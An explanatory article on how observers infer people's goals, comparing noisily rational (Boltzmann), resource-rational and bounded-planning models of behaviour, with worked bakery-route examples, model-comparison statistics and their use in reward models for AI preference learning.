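# Active inference, noisy rationality and resource rationality as models of human goal-directed behaviour

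## Why does inferring a person's goals require a model of how people act?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals, and engineers want machines to infer their users' goals. The observer, which may be a person or a machine, sees only the actions of the person being observed (the actor), so any conclusion about the actor's goals depends on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions.

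Three such assumptions have become general models of goal-directed behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, model treats people as maximisers who make random mistakes, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. The resource-rational model treats them as making good use of limited time and thought. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats them as acting to bring about the outcomes they expect while reducing their uncertainty about the world. The three models often agree, but when they differ, an observer who swaps one for another may infer a different goal from the same behaviour.

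For example, a walker is going to a bakery to buy bread and can take either of two equally long routes. One passes a noticeboard showing which of two market stalls is open today. The walker doesn't know which stall is open and doesn't need to know to buy bread, but takes that route anyway. An observer across the street knows the neighbourhood but not the walker's errand, and wonders whether the walker is going to the bakery or to the market just beyond it.

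### Bayes' rule for goals

Probability theory gives the observer a recipe, Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave each goal before seeing anything. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the products so that they add up to one (∝ means "proportional to"). This gives the posterior, P(goal | actions). The observer sees the actions on the street but has to get the likelihood from a model of the person, which is a theory of how people with goals behave.

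The goal an observer infers depends on how the observer thinks people act, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the bakery and the market are equally likely destinations, then sees the person take the route past the noticeboard. Someone going to the market has good reason to read the noticeboard, so put the chance of their taking that route at 90 per cent. If people care only about their errand, someone going to the bakery is equally likely to take either route, and Bayes' rule gives the market a probability of 64 per cent. If the observer instead thinks people like to find things out, even useless things, and puts the bakery-goer's chance of passing the noticeboard at 80 per cent, the same walk and the same prior give the market a probability of 53 per cent.

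Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave this idea its best-known form in psychology in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Inverse planning uses a model of how people plan actions to reach their goals, and works back from the actions to the goals that probably produced them. They compare it to vision, where the brain works back from a flat image to solid objects. Both problems are ill-posed, because many causes fit the same evidence. A woman in the street who stops, turns and runs the other way may have changed her mind, may have just posted a letter on her way somewhere else, or may simply be erratic.

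Most actions come in sequences, and the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from written descriptions of behaviour, computes this product and combines it with a prior that favours nearby goals. Assumptions about people can therefore enter through the prior as well as the likelihood.

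Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested how well combinations of three priors and five likelihoods matched people's judgements about Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares. Changing the prior made a small difference to the match, while changing the likelihood made a dramatic difference. The worst likelihood assumed an actor who works out an efficient plan before moving, and likelihoods based on an actor who plans along the way did far better. The design of the puzzles widened that gap, since the plan-first likelihood could not tell the goals apart in two of the three types of map. Even so, the result fits the logic of Bayes' rule, in which the inference depends mostly on the model of the actor once there are actions to explain.

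### The vocabulary of planning

To compute a likelihood, the observer needs a description of the actor's situation. This is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the actor, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward in each case. It usually also includes a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and shot, the outcome is uncertain, and every stroke loses the player one point.

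Reward is a number for how good or bad an outcome or action is for the actor. In an example from *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, a predator may be hiding behind a bush, and staying put when it is there has a much lower reward than running away when it isn't. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at the fork, take each route half the time".

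Unlike the golfers, who can see the ball, the walker cannot see which stall is open. Under this partial observability, where part of the state is hidden, the actor has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. Baker and colleagues assumed actors who see everything. That assumption would remove the puzzle in the bakery scene, because a walker who already knows which stall is open can learn nothing from the noticeboard. Accounting for beliefs makes the observer's job harder. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers the goal and beliefs together by finding the combination that best explains the actions.

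Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p log p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. If the two stalls are equally likely to be the open one, the entropy of the walker's belief is one bit (taking logarithms to base 2), the same as for a fair coin toss. If the walker is 90 per cent sure which stall is open, it is about 0.47 bits, and once the walker has read the noticeboard, it is zero.

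Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes, which is zero when the two match and grows as they separate. If bakery-goers take the noticeboard route 80 per cent of the time (p) and an observer assumes 50 per cent (q), the divergence is about 0.28 bits. Swapping p and q gives a different number (0.32 here), so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

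### Predicting actors and predicting observers

A "good model of human behaviour" can mean two things that are easily confused. An actor test checks whether the model predicts what people do. An observer test checks whether the model infers the same goals from people's actions as human onlookers do. Because onlookers can be wrong, a model that copies their mistakes will pass the observer test without identifying what the actor wanted.

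Zhang and colleagues had participants attempt 23 Sokoban puzzles, nine of them impossible, and then judge which of two goals another player was pursuing on the same maps. The best account of these judgements used a planner to calculate how likely the player's moves were under each goal, even though the planner only partly matched how participants had acted themselves. On maps where the two goals called for different moves, 88 per cent of participants made the move the researchers expected, against 82 per cent for the planner. But participants gave up on impossible puzzles after about 15 steps on average, while the planner took about 36.

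The results can diverge much further than that. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two older datasets. In one, which covers 9,831 problems, the share of people choosing a gamble correlated only 0.48 with the rule "take the higher expected value" (the higher average payoff). A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is none. In the other, people ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each one showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated 0.98 with the inferences of a rational model. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlations were still 0.90 to 0.93. It seems that people do not choose very rationally but assume that others do.

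The contrast is real but smaller than the two numbers suggest. Only the gambles involved risk, and the rule for them was strict and gave a yes-or-no answer, while the model for the sweets allowed for noisy choice. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict how others choose between the same gambles. Liu and colleagues did not do this, but they cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich that is consistent with the contrast. It found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves.

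### How researchers score a model

The basic score for an actor test is again the likelihood, here the probability that the model gave to all the observed actions. Suppose ten walkers all want bread and eight of them take the noticeboard route. A model that treats the two routes as equally likely gives that particular sequence of choices a probability of about 0.001. A model that gives each walker an 80 per cent chance of taking the noticeboard route gives it about 0.007. Researchers use the logarithm because products of many small probabilities soon become unmanageably small. The log-likelihoods (to base e) in this example are −6.9 and −5.0.

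But the 80 per cent came from the same ten walkers, so of course it fits them. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, take this to its absurd end with a model that has one adjustable number, or parameter, for every choice, set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly and explains nothing. The cleanest remedy is held-out prediction: fit the model to some of the data and score it on the rest. Where data are too few or too entangled to split, researchers charge a penalty for each parameter instead. With k parameters, T choices and the best log-likelihood the model can reach, the two common scores are

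AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k log T

and lower is better on both. AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. The toss-up model has no parameters and scores 13.9 either way. The preference model has one, and scores 12.0 on AIC and 12.3 on BIC, so it wins. Had a single walker gone the other way, leaving seven out of ten, the refitted preference model would score 14.2 and 14.5 and lose. Small samples are that fragile.

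One model may also suit some people and not others. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* defines a model's exceedance probability as the probability that it is more common in the population than any other model in the comparison. With a large enough sample, a model that describes 60 per cent of people will have an exceedance probability close to 1, even though its rival describes the other 40 per cent. Protected exceedance probability is more cautious because it allows for the possibility that all the models are equally good. *Aberrant computational mechanisms of social learning and decision-making*, a study of psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers, shows why individual results are worth checking too, since random responding described 16 participants better than the best-fitting model overall.

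All these scores only rank the models included in the comparison, and the best of a poor set can still be poor. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which the data came from a learner, but a model that ignores reward and repeats its earlier choices outscored one that responds to wins and losses. Simulating the fitted model exposes this kind of failure. They also recommend generating artificial data from each model and checking that the scoring picks the right one. In their example, with noisy choices, it identified the most complex of five models only 30 per cent of the time. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* discusses a recent argument by Piray that many published comparisons may have had too little data to distinguish between their models. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, another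 reply to Piray, finds little consensus on how to check this.

Tests of goal-inference models mostly measure correlation with people's judgements, but even a crude model can correlate highly. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked at various points where it was heading. Inverse planning with a goal that could change along the way correlated 0.97 with the answers. A simple heuristic, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. A small group of trials distinguished the two models. In these trials, the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, the dot might have gone around a wall even though a gap offered a shortcut to one of the goals. People took the detour as evidence against that goal, which the heuristic could not do because it used only the latest movement. An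 overall correlation therefore does little to distinguish competing models unless the experiment includes cases in which they disagree.

### Why machines that learn preferences need such a model

An AI system that learns what people want has evidence such as clicks, corrections, purchases, or a rater's choice between two draft answers, and it needs a rule that connects this evidence to what the person values. The rule may be an explicit formula or an unwritten assumption inside a trained network, which is harder to inspect. Liu and colleagues point out that a system has to predict and interpret behaviour before it can find useful ways to help, judge whether a reply would do harm, or learn an individual's values.

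Researchers tested language models from 2024, which newer systems have since replaced, for unstated assumptions about how people act. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble people would pick, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's real choices correlated about half as strongly with it. Yet its inferences about which sweets people liked correlated 0.97 with those of human observers, so a check of whether its inferences sounded sensible would have missed the error in its predictions. A machine that should learn what people want has to be tested against their actual choices, while agreement with human observers matters more when people have to understand the machine.

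The same mathematics can also be used to infer how a person acts when the goal is already known. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 400 older adults talked their way through a set shopping task in a supermarket. Because the task fixed the goal, the researchers could use each person's choices to estimate how closely that person followed the better options. A system that learns preferences usually starts without information about either the person's goal or how that person pursues goals, so it has to assume something about how the person acts before it can infer the goal.

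## What does the noisily rational model assume about people?

The Boltzmann-rational model's picture of people as maximisers who sometimes slip comes down to a formula for the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The value of an action, Q_g(s, a), is the total reward the actor can expect from taking action a in state s and then continuing towards goal g. The model divides each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions to get the probability of choosing that action. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly choice depends on value.

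Only differences in value matter, as the ratio of two actions' probabilities shows:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (Q(a) − Q(b)))

Suppose one street gets a person home a minute sooner than another, and each extra minute reduces their reward by one unit. They take the quicker street 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time with β = 3. At β = 0 they choose at random, regardless of value. As β → ∞ they always take the best action, or choose evenly among those that tie for best.

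β means little until the observer fixes the units of reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. If each second costs one unit instead of each minute, a β of 1 becomes one-sixtieth, though the person behaves exactly as before. Comparing β between two studies therefore says nothing about whose participants were more rational unless both studies measured reward in the same way.

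In the bakery example, both routes serve a walker who wants only bread equally well, so they have the same value, q:

P(noticeboard route) = exp(βq) / (exp(βq) + exp(βq)) = 1/2

The answer is the same for every β. For someone going to the market, the noticeboard route is worth more because it may save a trip to a closed stall. If β times that extra value is 2.2, they take this route 90 per cent of the time. From these two likelihoods, the observer calculated a 64 per cent probability that the walker was going to the market.

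### From Luce's choice rule to reward models

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann-rational model back to this rule. Making strength an exponential function of reward produces the formula above, which has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. A tribute to Luce in Decision Science News describes his theory as intentionally simple. For instance, it left out the similarity between options. When the theory failed, researchers could usually see which assumption needed revising.

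Computer scientists adopted the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Because the same behaviour usually fits several reward functions, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of searching for a single one. Their likelihood for each step is the Boltzmann formula, where β represents the observer's confidence in the actor's ability to choose well. They give little psychological justification for the exponential, saying mainly that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with.

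A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same form by a different argument. They wanted to learn Pittsburgh taxi drivers' preferences from their routes. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of each type of road and turn, so they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no further preferences. This makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward. The model has no separate β because the reward weights absorb it.

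Reward models for AI systems use the case with two options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of draft answers, and developers train a reward model to score answers so that the scores account for those choices. If answers i and j have rewards r_i and r_j, the formula becomes

P(i preferred to j) = exp(β r_i) / (exp(β r_i) + exp(β r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r_i − r_j)))

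This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, before Luce's rule. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), researchers who learn rewards from human feedback usually model that feedback as Boltzmann-rational.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the noisily rational model to almost anything a person might do to a robot. It treats someone who demonstrates a task as choosing among all the movements they could have made, and someone who switches the robot off as choosing a stationary robot over whatever it was about to do. The observer has to supply the list of options, and may infer the wrong reward if the list is wrong.

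### What the formula builds in

Most of the model's assumptions are built into Q. For choices to follow Q, people must act as if they knew the value of every available action. The standard calculation of Q also assumes that they have a correct model of the world and plan to the end of the task. This leaves out people who misremember which street is closed, look only two turnings ahead, or overlook an option. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who wants to cross a city and considers walking and taking a taxi, but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. The formula treats the bicycle as an option the person valued correctly and rejected. An observer who also infers the person's beliefs can calculate Q from those beliefs instead of from a correct model of the world.

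Because Q is assumed to be so accurate, the random slips have to account for all of a person's imperfections. The model makes slips rarer when they would lose more value, which is partly realistic, since options that are close in value are harder to compare. But some choices are hard for other reasons. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but settles for the blue one when the way to the orange one is harder to find. If the best path is just as long in the easy maze as in the hard one, the formula gives the same probabilities in both, because it depends on the value of each action and not on how much thought it takes to work out that value.

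The model also assumes that a person's mistakes are independent. If a walker has a 10 per cent chance of taking a certain wrong turning, the model implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking it five days running, yet a walker with a bad map would do so routinely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for reward models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Developers usually fix a single β for all raters and comparisons, which treats a shared bias as uniform noise. They propose using a language model to estimate how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lowering β for the suspect comparisons. This gives biased answers less weight, but the formula still cannot represent the direction of a bias.

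Finally, the model assumes that the actor does not seek information for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir exclude people who try out actions to explore. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also notes that the formula does not itself model learning or exploration, and has to add a separate assumption that the learner's estimates of reward approach the truth over time. Information has value in the formula when it helps with the errand, as it does for the person going to the market. It has none for the person buying bread, unless the observer adds curiosity to the reward as one of the things the person wants.

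### Duplicate options and the LESS model

In the noisily rational model, the ratio of two actions' probabilities does not depend on what other actions are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Pitis shows how independence leads to an exponential choice rule. Suppose the odds between two options are some function f of the difference in their values. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so f(x) × f(y) = f(x + y), where x is the difference in value between a and b, and y is the difference between b and c. If better options must also be more likely, f must be exponential. With only two options, this product rule does not apply, and many other increasing functions would satisfy the same conditions. Independence therefore cannot justify using the exponential for a single pairwise comparison, as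 reward models do.

The model has a problem when two options are nearly the same. Suppose the walker can follow the noticeboard route on either pavement, with a clear view of the noticeboard from both, and the observer lists these as separate options. There are now three equally good ways to the bakery, each with a probability of 1/3, so the chance of passing the noticeboard rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For someone going to the market, it rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Listing the pavements separately is enough to lower the observer's probability that the walker is going to the market from 64 to 59 per cent.

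Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, in which the formula predicts that painting half the buses another colour will draw commuters out of their cars. In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent.

Bobu and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable for physical movement, because anyone can shift a path slightly and get another that is almost identical. Their alternative is LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each path's exponential by the path's total similarity to all the available paths, including itself:

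P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of path to all paths)

If the two pavements count as identical and the noticeboard route as completely different, the divisors are 2, 2 and 1, and the probability of the noticeboard route goes back to 1/2. In practice similarity is a matter of degree, and LESS calculates it from features such as a path's length and its distance from obstacles.

In a test of LESS, people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23 per cent would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact 41 per cent did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With so few people, this is decent evidence against the Boltzmann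 prediction but much weaker evidence that LESS is right. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

Similarity also affects how much an observer learns. An observer using the Boltzmann formula learns too little from a demonstrated path with many close neighbours, because the formula spreads probability over all of them, and too much from a path with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people show a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug, and ran each inference several times with different random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann formula in two of the three tasks, but the Boltzmann formula was more consistent when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. LESS also depends on the observer choosing the right features, since two paths that look alike to the observer may look different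 to the person choosing between them.

### Slips on single actions or on whole trajectories

An observer also has to decide whether people make errors at each step or when choosing a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions). Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One path branches off at the start, while the other two share a road and separate later. If the actor chooses among whole paths, each has a probability of 1/3. If the actor chooses at each fork, the first path has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

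Ziebart and colleagues regard the second answer as a fault, because it depends on where the roads fork and can change for the return journey. Their whole-path model also predicted the taxi drivers' routes slightly better. But the whole-path model has the duplicates problem. If the two paths that share a road differ only in which side of a tree they pass, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 seems more sensible.

The two versions give different results because they value later choices differently. The usual Q is the value of an action if every later choice is perfect, although the same formula implies that the actor will keep slipping. Cundy and Filan describe a consistent version in which Q allows for those slips, so a walker who sometimes stumbles would keep away from a cliff edge. Pitis derives a third version, in which Q includes a bonus for having a choice, equal to the entropy of the later choice divided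 by β. In the three-path example, this bonus doubles the odds of taking the shared road, which returns each path's probability to 1/3. When the environment involves no chance, slipping over whole paths is therefore equivalent to slipping at each fork with this bonus included. The bakery walker has only one choice to make, so all these versions give 1/2.

### The case for the model

The formula is popular despite these doubtful assumptions, partly because it tolerates mistakes. For any finite β, every action has some probability under every goal, so one wrong turning cannot rule out the true goal. Jeon and colleagues show that as β → ∞, every choice becomes a strict constraint that the chosen option was at least as good as all the others, and a single mistake can make the true reward impossible. The formula is also simple, with one parameter besides the rewards, and convenient to compute.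 Ziebart and colleagues could work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials on the way, instead of listing every route through a network of more than 300,000 road segments.

The main theoretical argument for the formula is that it assumes very little beyond how well a person does on average. Suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and an observer knows only that the person loses half a minute on average compared with the best route. The person might split their trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first three-quarters of the time and the third the rest of the time. These patterns have entropies of 1 bit and 0.81 bits. The highest entropy possible with that average loss is 1.30 bits, which comes from taking the three routes with probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent. The Boltzmann formula gives these same probabilities when β = 0.83. Jeon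 and colleagues prove that, for any given average shortfall, the distribution with the highest entropy is a Boltzmann one, and that a larger shortfall means a lower β.

They go too far in concluding that the formula is equivalent to satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people accept an option that is good enough. Simon's satisficer rejects everything below a threshold, while the derivation fixes only the average and leaves some probability on even the worst option. Maximum entropy is a reasonable default for an observer who knows nothing else about the actor, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

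Other derivations give the same formula, including one that starts from the idea behind the resource-rational model, that thinking takes time and effort. Pitis takes their agreement as a sign that the formula is important. The agreement is weaker evidence about people, because several of the derivations assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the people choosing paths around an obstacle did not behave as that assumption predicts.

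## What does the resource-rational model assume about people?

The resource-rational model assumes that people make mistakes because thinking takes time and attention, whereas the noisily rational model treats mistakes as random slips without explaining them further. A person could use the time and attention needed to work out the best action for something else, so a quick method that usually gives a good result can be better than a slow one that always gives the best.

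The standard definition comes from the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*. Of all the mental strategies a person could use, the resource-rational one is the strategy h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of carrying out h]

where E stands for the expected (average) value. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the strategy ties up, priced at what they would be worth elsewhere. The comparison includes only strategies that a human brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the brain has a limited set of basic operations, each of which takes time. Counting and remembering are among them, but applying Bayes' theorem is not.

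For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the remaining five, because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75. One of the remaining gambles might well be better, but finding out takes effort. Simon called this strategy satisficing, and for some problems of this kind it is the best one available.

The definition alone doesn't give an observer a likelihood. To get one, researchers have to decide which strategies are available and how much time or mental effort each takes, and they have done this in very different ways.

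### Deciding when to stop thinking

One way is to treat each step of thought as an action with a price. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe thinking as a Markov decision process of its own. The state is everything the person has worked out so far. The person can either do another computation, such as imagining how one of the routes would turn out, or stop and act. Each computation costs c, and stopping earns the expected utility of whichever option now looks best. The aim is to maximise

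E[utility of the option that looks best after N computations − cN]

where N depends on what the person finds along the way. The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the final choice, less its own cost and the cost of any computations that follow. When no computation has a positive value, the person should stop.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of guessing whether a share price will go up or down. A right guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The probability that the price will rise is unknown, and each thought produces one piece of evidence that points up with that same probability. Someone who starts with no idea of that probability has an expected score of 0. One thought raises the chance of a right guess to 2/3 and the expected score to 1/3. A second thought has a 2/3 chance of agreeing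 with the first, which would raise the expected score to 1/2. Otherwise it cancels the first, and the expected score goes back to 0. On average, the expected score stays at 1/3, so a person who looks only one thought ahead will stop after the first.

That is too early to stop if the penalty for thinking is small. The person could have a second thought and then, only if the first two conflict, a third. This raises the expected score to 0.4 for an average of one and a third extra thoughts, which is worthwhile if the penalty for each extra thought is less than 0.05 points. Hay and colleagues show that someone who looks only one computation ahead often stops thinking too early, and never too late.

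Looking further ahead can be harder than making the original decision, because it means finding the best sequence of thoughts. Callaway and colleagues approximate that sequence with a program that estimates the benefit of thinking. This benefit lies between the benefit of one more thought and the benefit of knowing everything, and the program learns from practice how to weight the two. In the guessing task, it scored within about 5 per cent of the best possible strategy. They suggest that people also learn from experience which thoughts are worth having.

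Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal thinker's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the share example, knowing the answer would be worth one point, so at 0.02 points per thought the average cannot be more than 50. In a particular case, though, the evidence may keep balancing out, and even an optimal thinker can think for longer than the decision is worth. So an observer who watches someone agonise over a small choice can't conclude that they are thinking badly, or that the choice matters a great deal to them.

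This approach explains why the agent in Jacob and colleagues' maze settles for the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to find. The better star isn't worth the longer search. The approach explains less in the bakery example. A walker who knows that both routes are equally good gains nothing from further thought and should take whichever comes to mind, but the theory doesn't predict which one that will be.

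### The cost of departing from a habit

Information-theoretic bounded rationality starts from the option that comes to mind. It doesn't model separate thoughts. Instead it assumes a default policy, π0, which gives the probability of each action before the person has thought about the present situation, and attaches a cost to departing from it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The person picks the policy π that maximises

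E[U] − (1/β) KL(π || π0) = Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π0(a))

where U(a) is the value of action a and 1/β is the price of each unit of divergence.

The solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) sets out. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the derivation subtracts a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1), where λ is a constant to be found (a Lagrange multiplier). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

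U(a) − (1/β)(log(π(a) / π0(a)) + 1) − λ = 0

Rearranging gives

log(π(a) / π0(a)) = βU(a) − 1 − βλ

The last two terms are the same for every action. Taking exponentials turns them into a constant multiplier, whose size follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

π(a) = π0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Σ π0(b) exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The objective is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, so this is the only maximum.

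If the default is uniform, π0 is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. As Cundy and Filan note, a Boltzmann-rational person is therefore making the best use of limited effort, provided they start indifferent between actions. With any other default, a person for whom β = 0 follows that default instead of choosing uniformly at random, because thinking takes more effort than it is worth.

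Suppose that the walker's habit favours the plain route over the noticeboard route by three to one. For someone buying bread, both routes have the same value, q:

P(plain route) = (3/4) exp(βq) / ((3/4) exp(βq) + (1/4) exp(βq)) = 3/4

This holds for every β, because departing from the habit is penalised and brings no gain. Someone with the same habit who is going to the market does gain by departing from it. In the earlier example, β times the extra value of the noticeboard route was 2.2, which multiplies the odds of taking it by nine, from 1:3 to 3:1. This person therefore takes the noticeboard route 75 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent as in the earlier example. The departure from habit is 0.79 bits.

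An observer who knows about the habit and sees the walker pass the noticeboard gives the market a probability of 75 per cent, compared with 64 per cent under the Boltzmann formula. If the habit had favoured the noticeboard route by three to one, the probability would be 56 per cent.

A default can also correct for duplicate options. When the observer lists the two pavements of the noticeboard route separately, default probabilities of 1/4 for each pavement and 1/2 for the plain route bring the chance of passing the noticeboard back to 1/2. The LESS model has this form, with a default that gives less probability to paths that have many near-copies.

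According to *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018), the best default is the person's own average behaviour over all the situations they face, because this minimises the average effort of departing from it. Neither route is better for trips to the bakery, so those trips cannot explain the walker's three-to-one habit. The walker would have to have picked it up on other errands, for which the plain route was usually better.

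### Why measure effort this way?

The case for Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of mental effort is weaker than the case for the algebra. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) compare thinking to drawing candidates at random until one is acceptable. If one candidate in eight is acceptable, this takes eight draws on average. They require effort to vary smoothly with the chance of success, to rise as that chance falls, and to add up across the stages of a search. Only a logarithm satisfies all these conditions, so a one-in-eight search takes three bits of effort, whether the person does it in one go or first narrows the field to half and then to a quarter of that half.

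Finding one candidate in 64 takes eight times as many draws as finding one in eight, but the model's measure of effort only doubles. The measure therefore fits people who can rule out options in groups better than it fits people who have to check them one at a time.

Ortega and colleagues also assume that a single number, β, can represent every limit on a person's thinking. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends this by arguing that using more of any resource goes with processing more information. Lieder and Griffiths disagree because a shortage of time is a different kind of limit from a small working memory. A hurried walker and a forgetful one may depart from the ideal by the same number of bits but make different mistakes.

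Some versions of the theory put a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. The formula for π is the same, with β set so that the divergence reaches the limit, but raising the stakes has a different effect. Suppose a person with no habit either way takes the noticeboard route to the market 90 per cent of the time, and the value of everything then doubles. Under a penalty, more thinking is now worthwhile, and the person takes that route 99 per cent of the time. Under a fixed limit, the figure stays at 90 per cent because the person was already thinking as much as the limit allows. An observer who assumes the wrong version will therefore misjudge how much a person cares.

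### Planning part of the way

Neither approach so far describes how someone makes a plan and then finds halfway through that it doesn't work. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who plans a little, acts on the plan, and plans again when it runs out. Writing ~ for "is drawn from", with goal g and with plan p, action a, state s and observation o at each time t, the model is:

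Goal: g ~ P(g)

Plan: p_t ~ P(p_t | s_t, p_{t−1}, g)

Action: a_t ~ P(a_t | s_t, p_t)

Next state: s_{t+1} ~ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

What the observer sees: o_{t+1} ~ P(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1})

The second line is where the limits come in. If the current plan still covers the present state, the person carries on with it and does no further thinking. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, the person draws a budget η, the maximum number of states to consider before acting:

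η ~ Negative-Binomial(r, q)

After considering each state, the person continues with probability q and is otherwise inclined to give up. The search ends the r-th time they are inclined to give up. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, for example, the average budget is 38 states. When r is more than 1, medium-sized budgets are the most common and very long searches are rare.

Within the budget, the person explores promising states first. The model uses a noisy version of A* search, a standard planning algorithm that always explores the state with the lowest estimated total cost. Here the probability of exploring state s next is

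P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / τ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal, and τ sets how random the search is. (This is a Boltzmann formula again, applied to what the person thinks about.) When the budget runs out, the person heads for the last state they selected, and then replans from there.

The observer cannot see the plans, and so has to add up over all the plans that might lie behind the actions:

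P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(actions | plans) P(plans | g)

where the sum runs over possible sequences of plans. In one of their puzzles, an agent needs keys to unlock the doors between it and a blue gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the value of every action would take this as strong evidence against the blue gem. An observer who allows for short plans can see it as a natural mistake for an agent that wants the blue gem. One bad plan also produces a whole run of connected mistakes, which independent slips cannot do.

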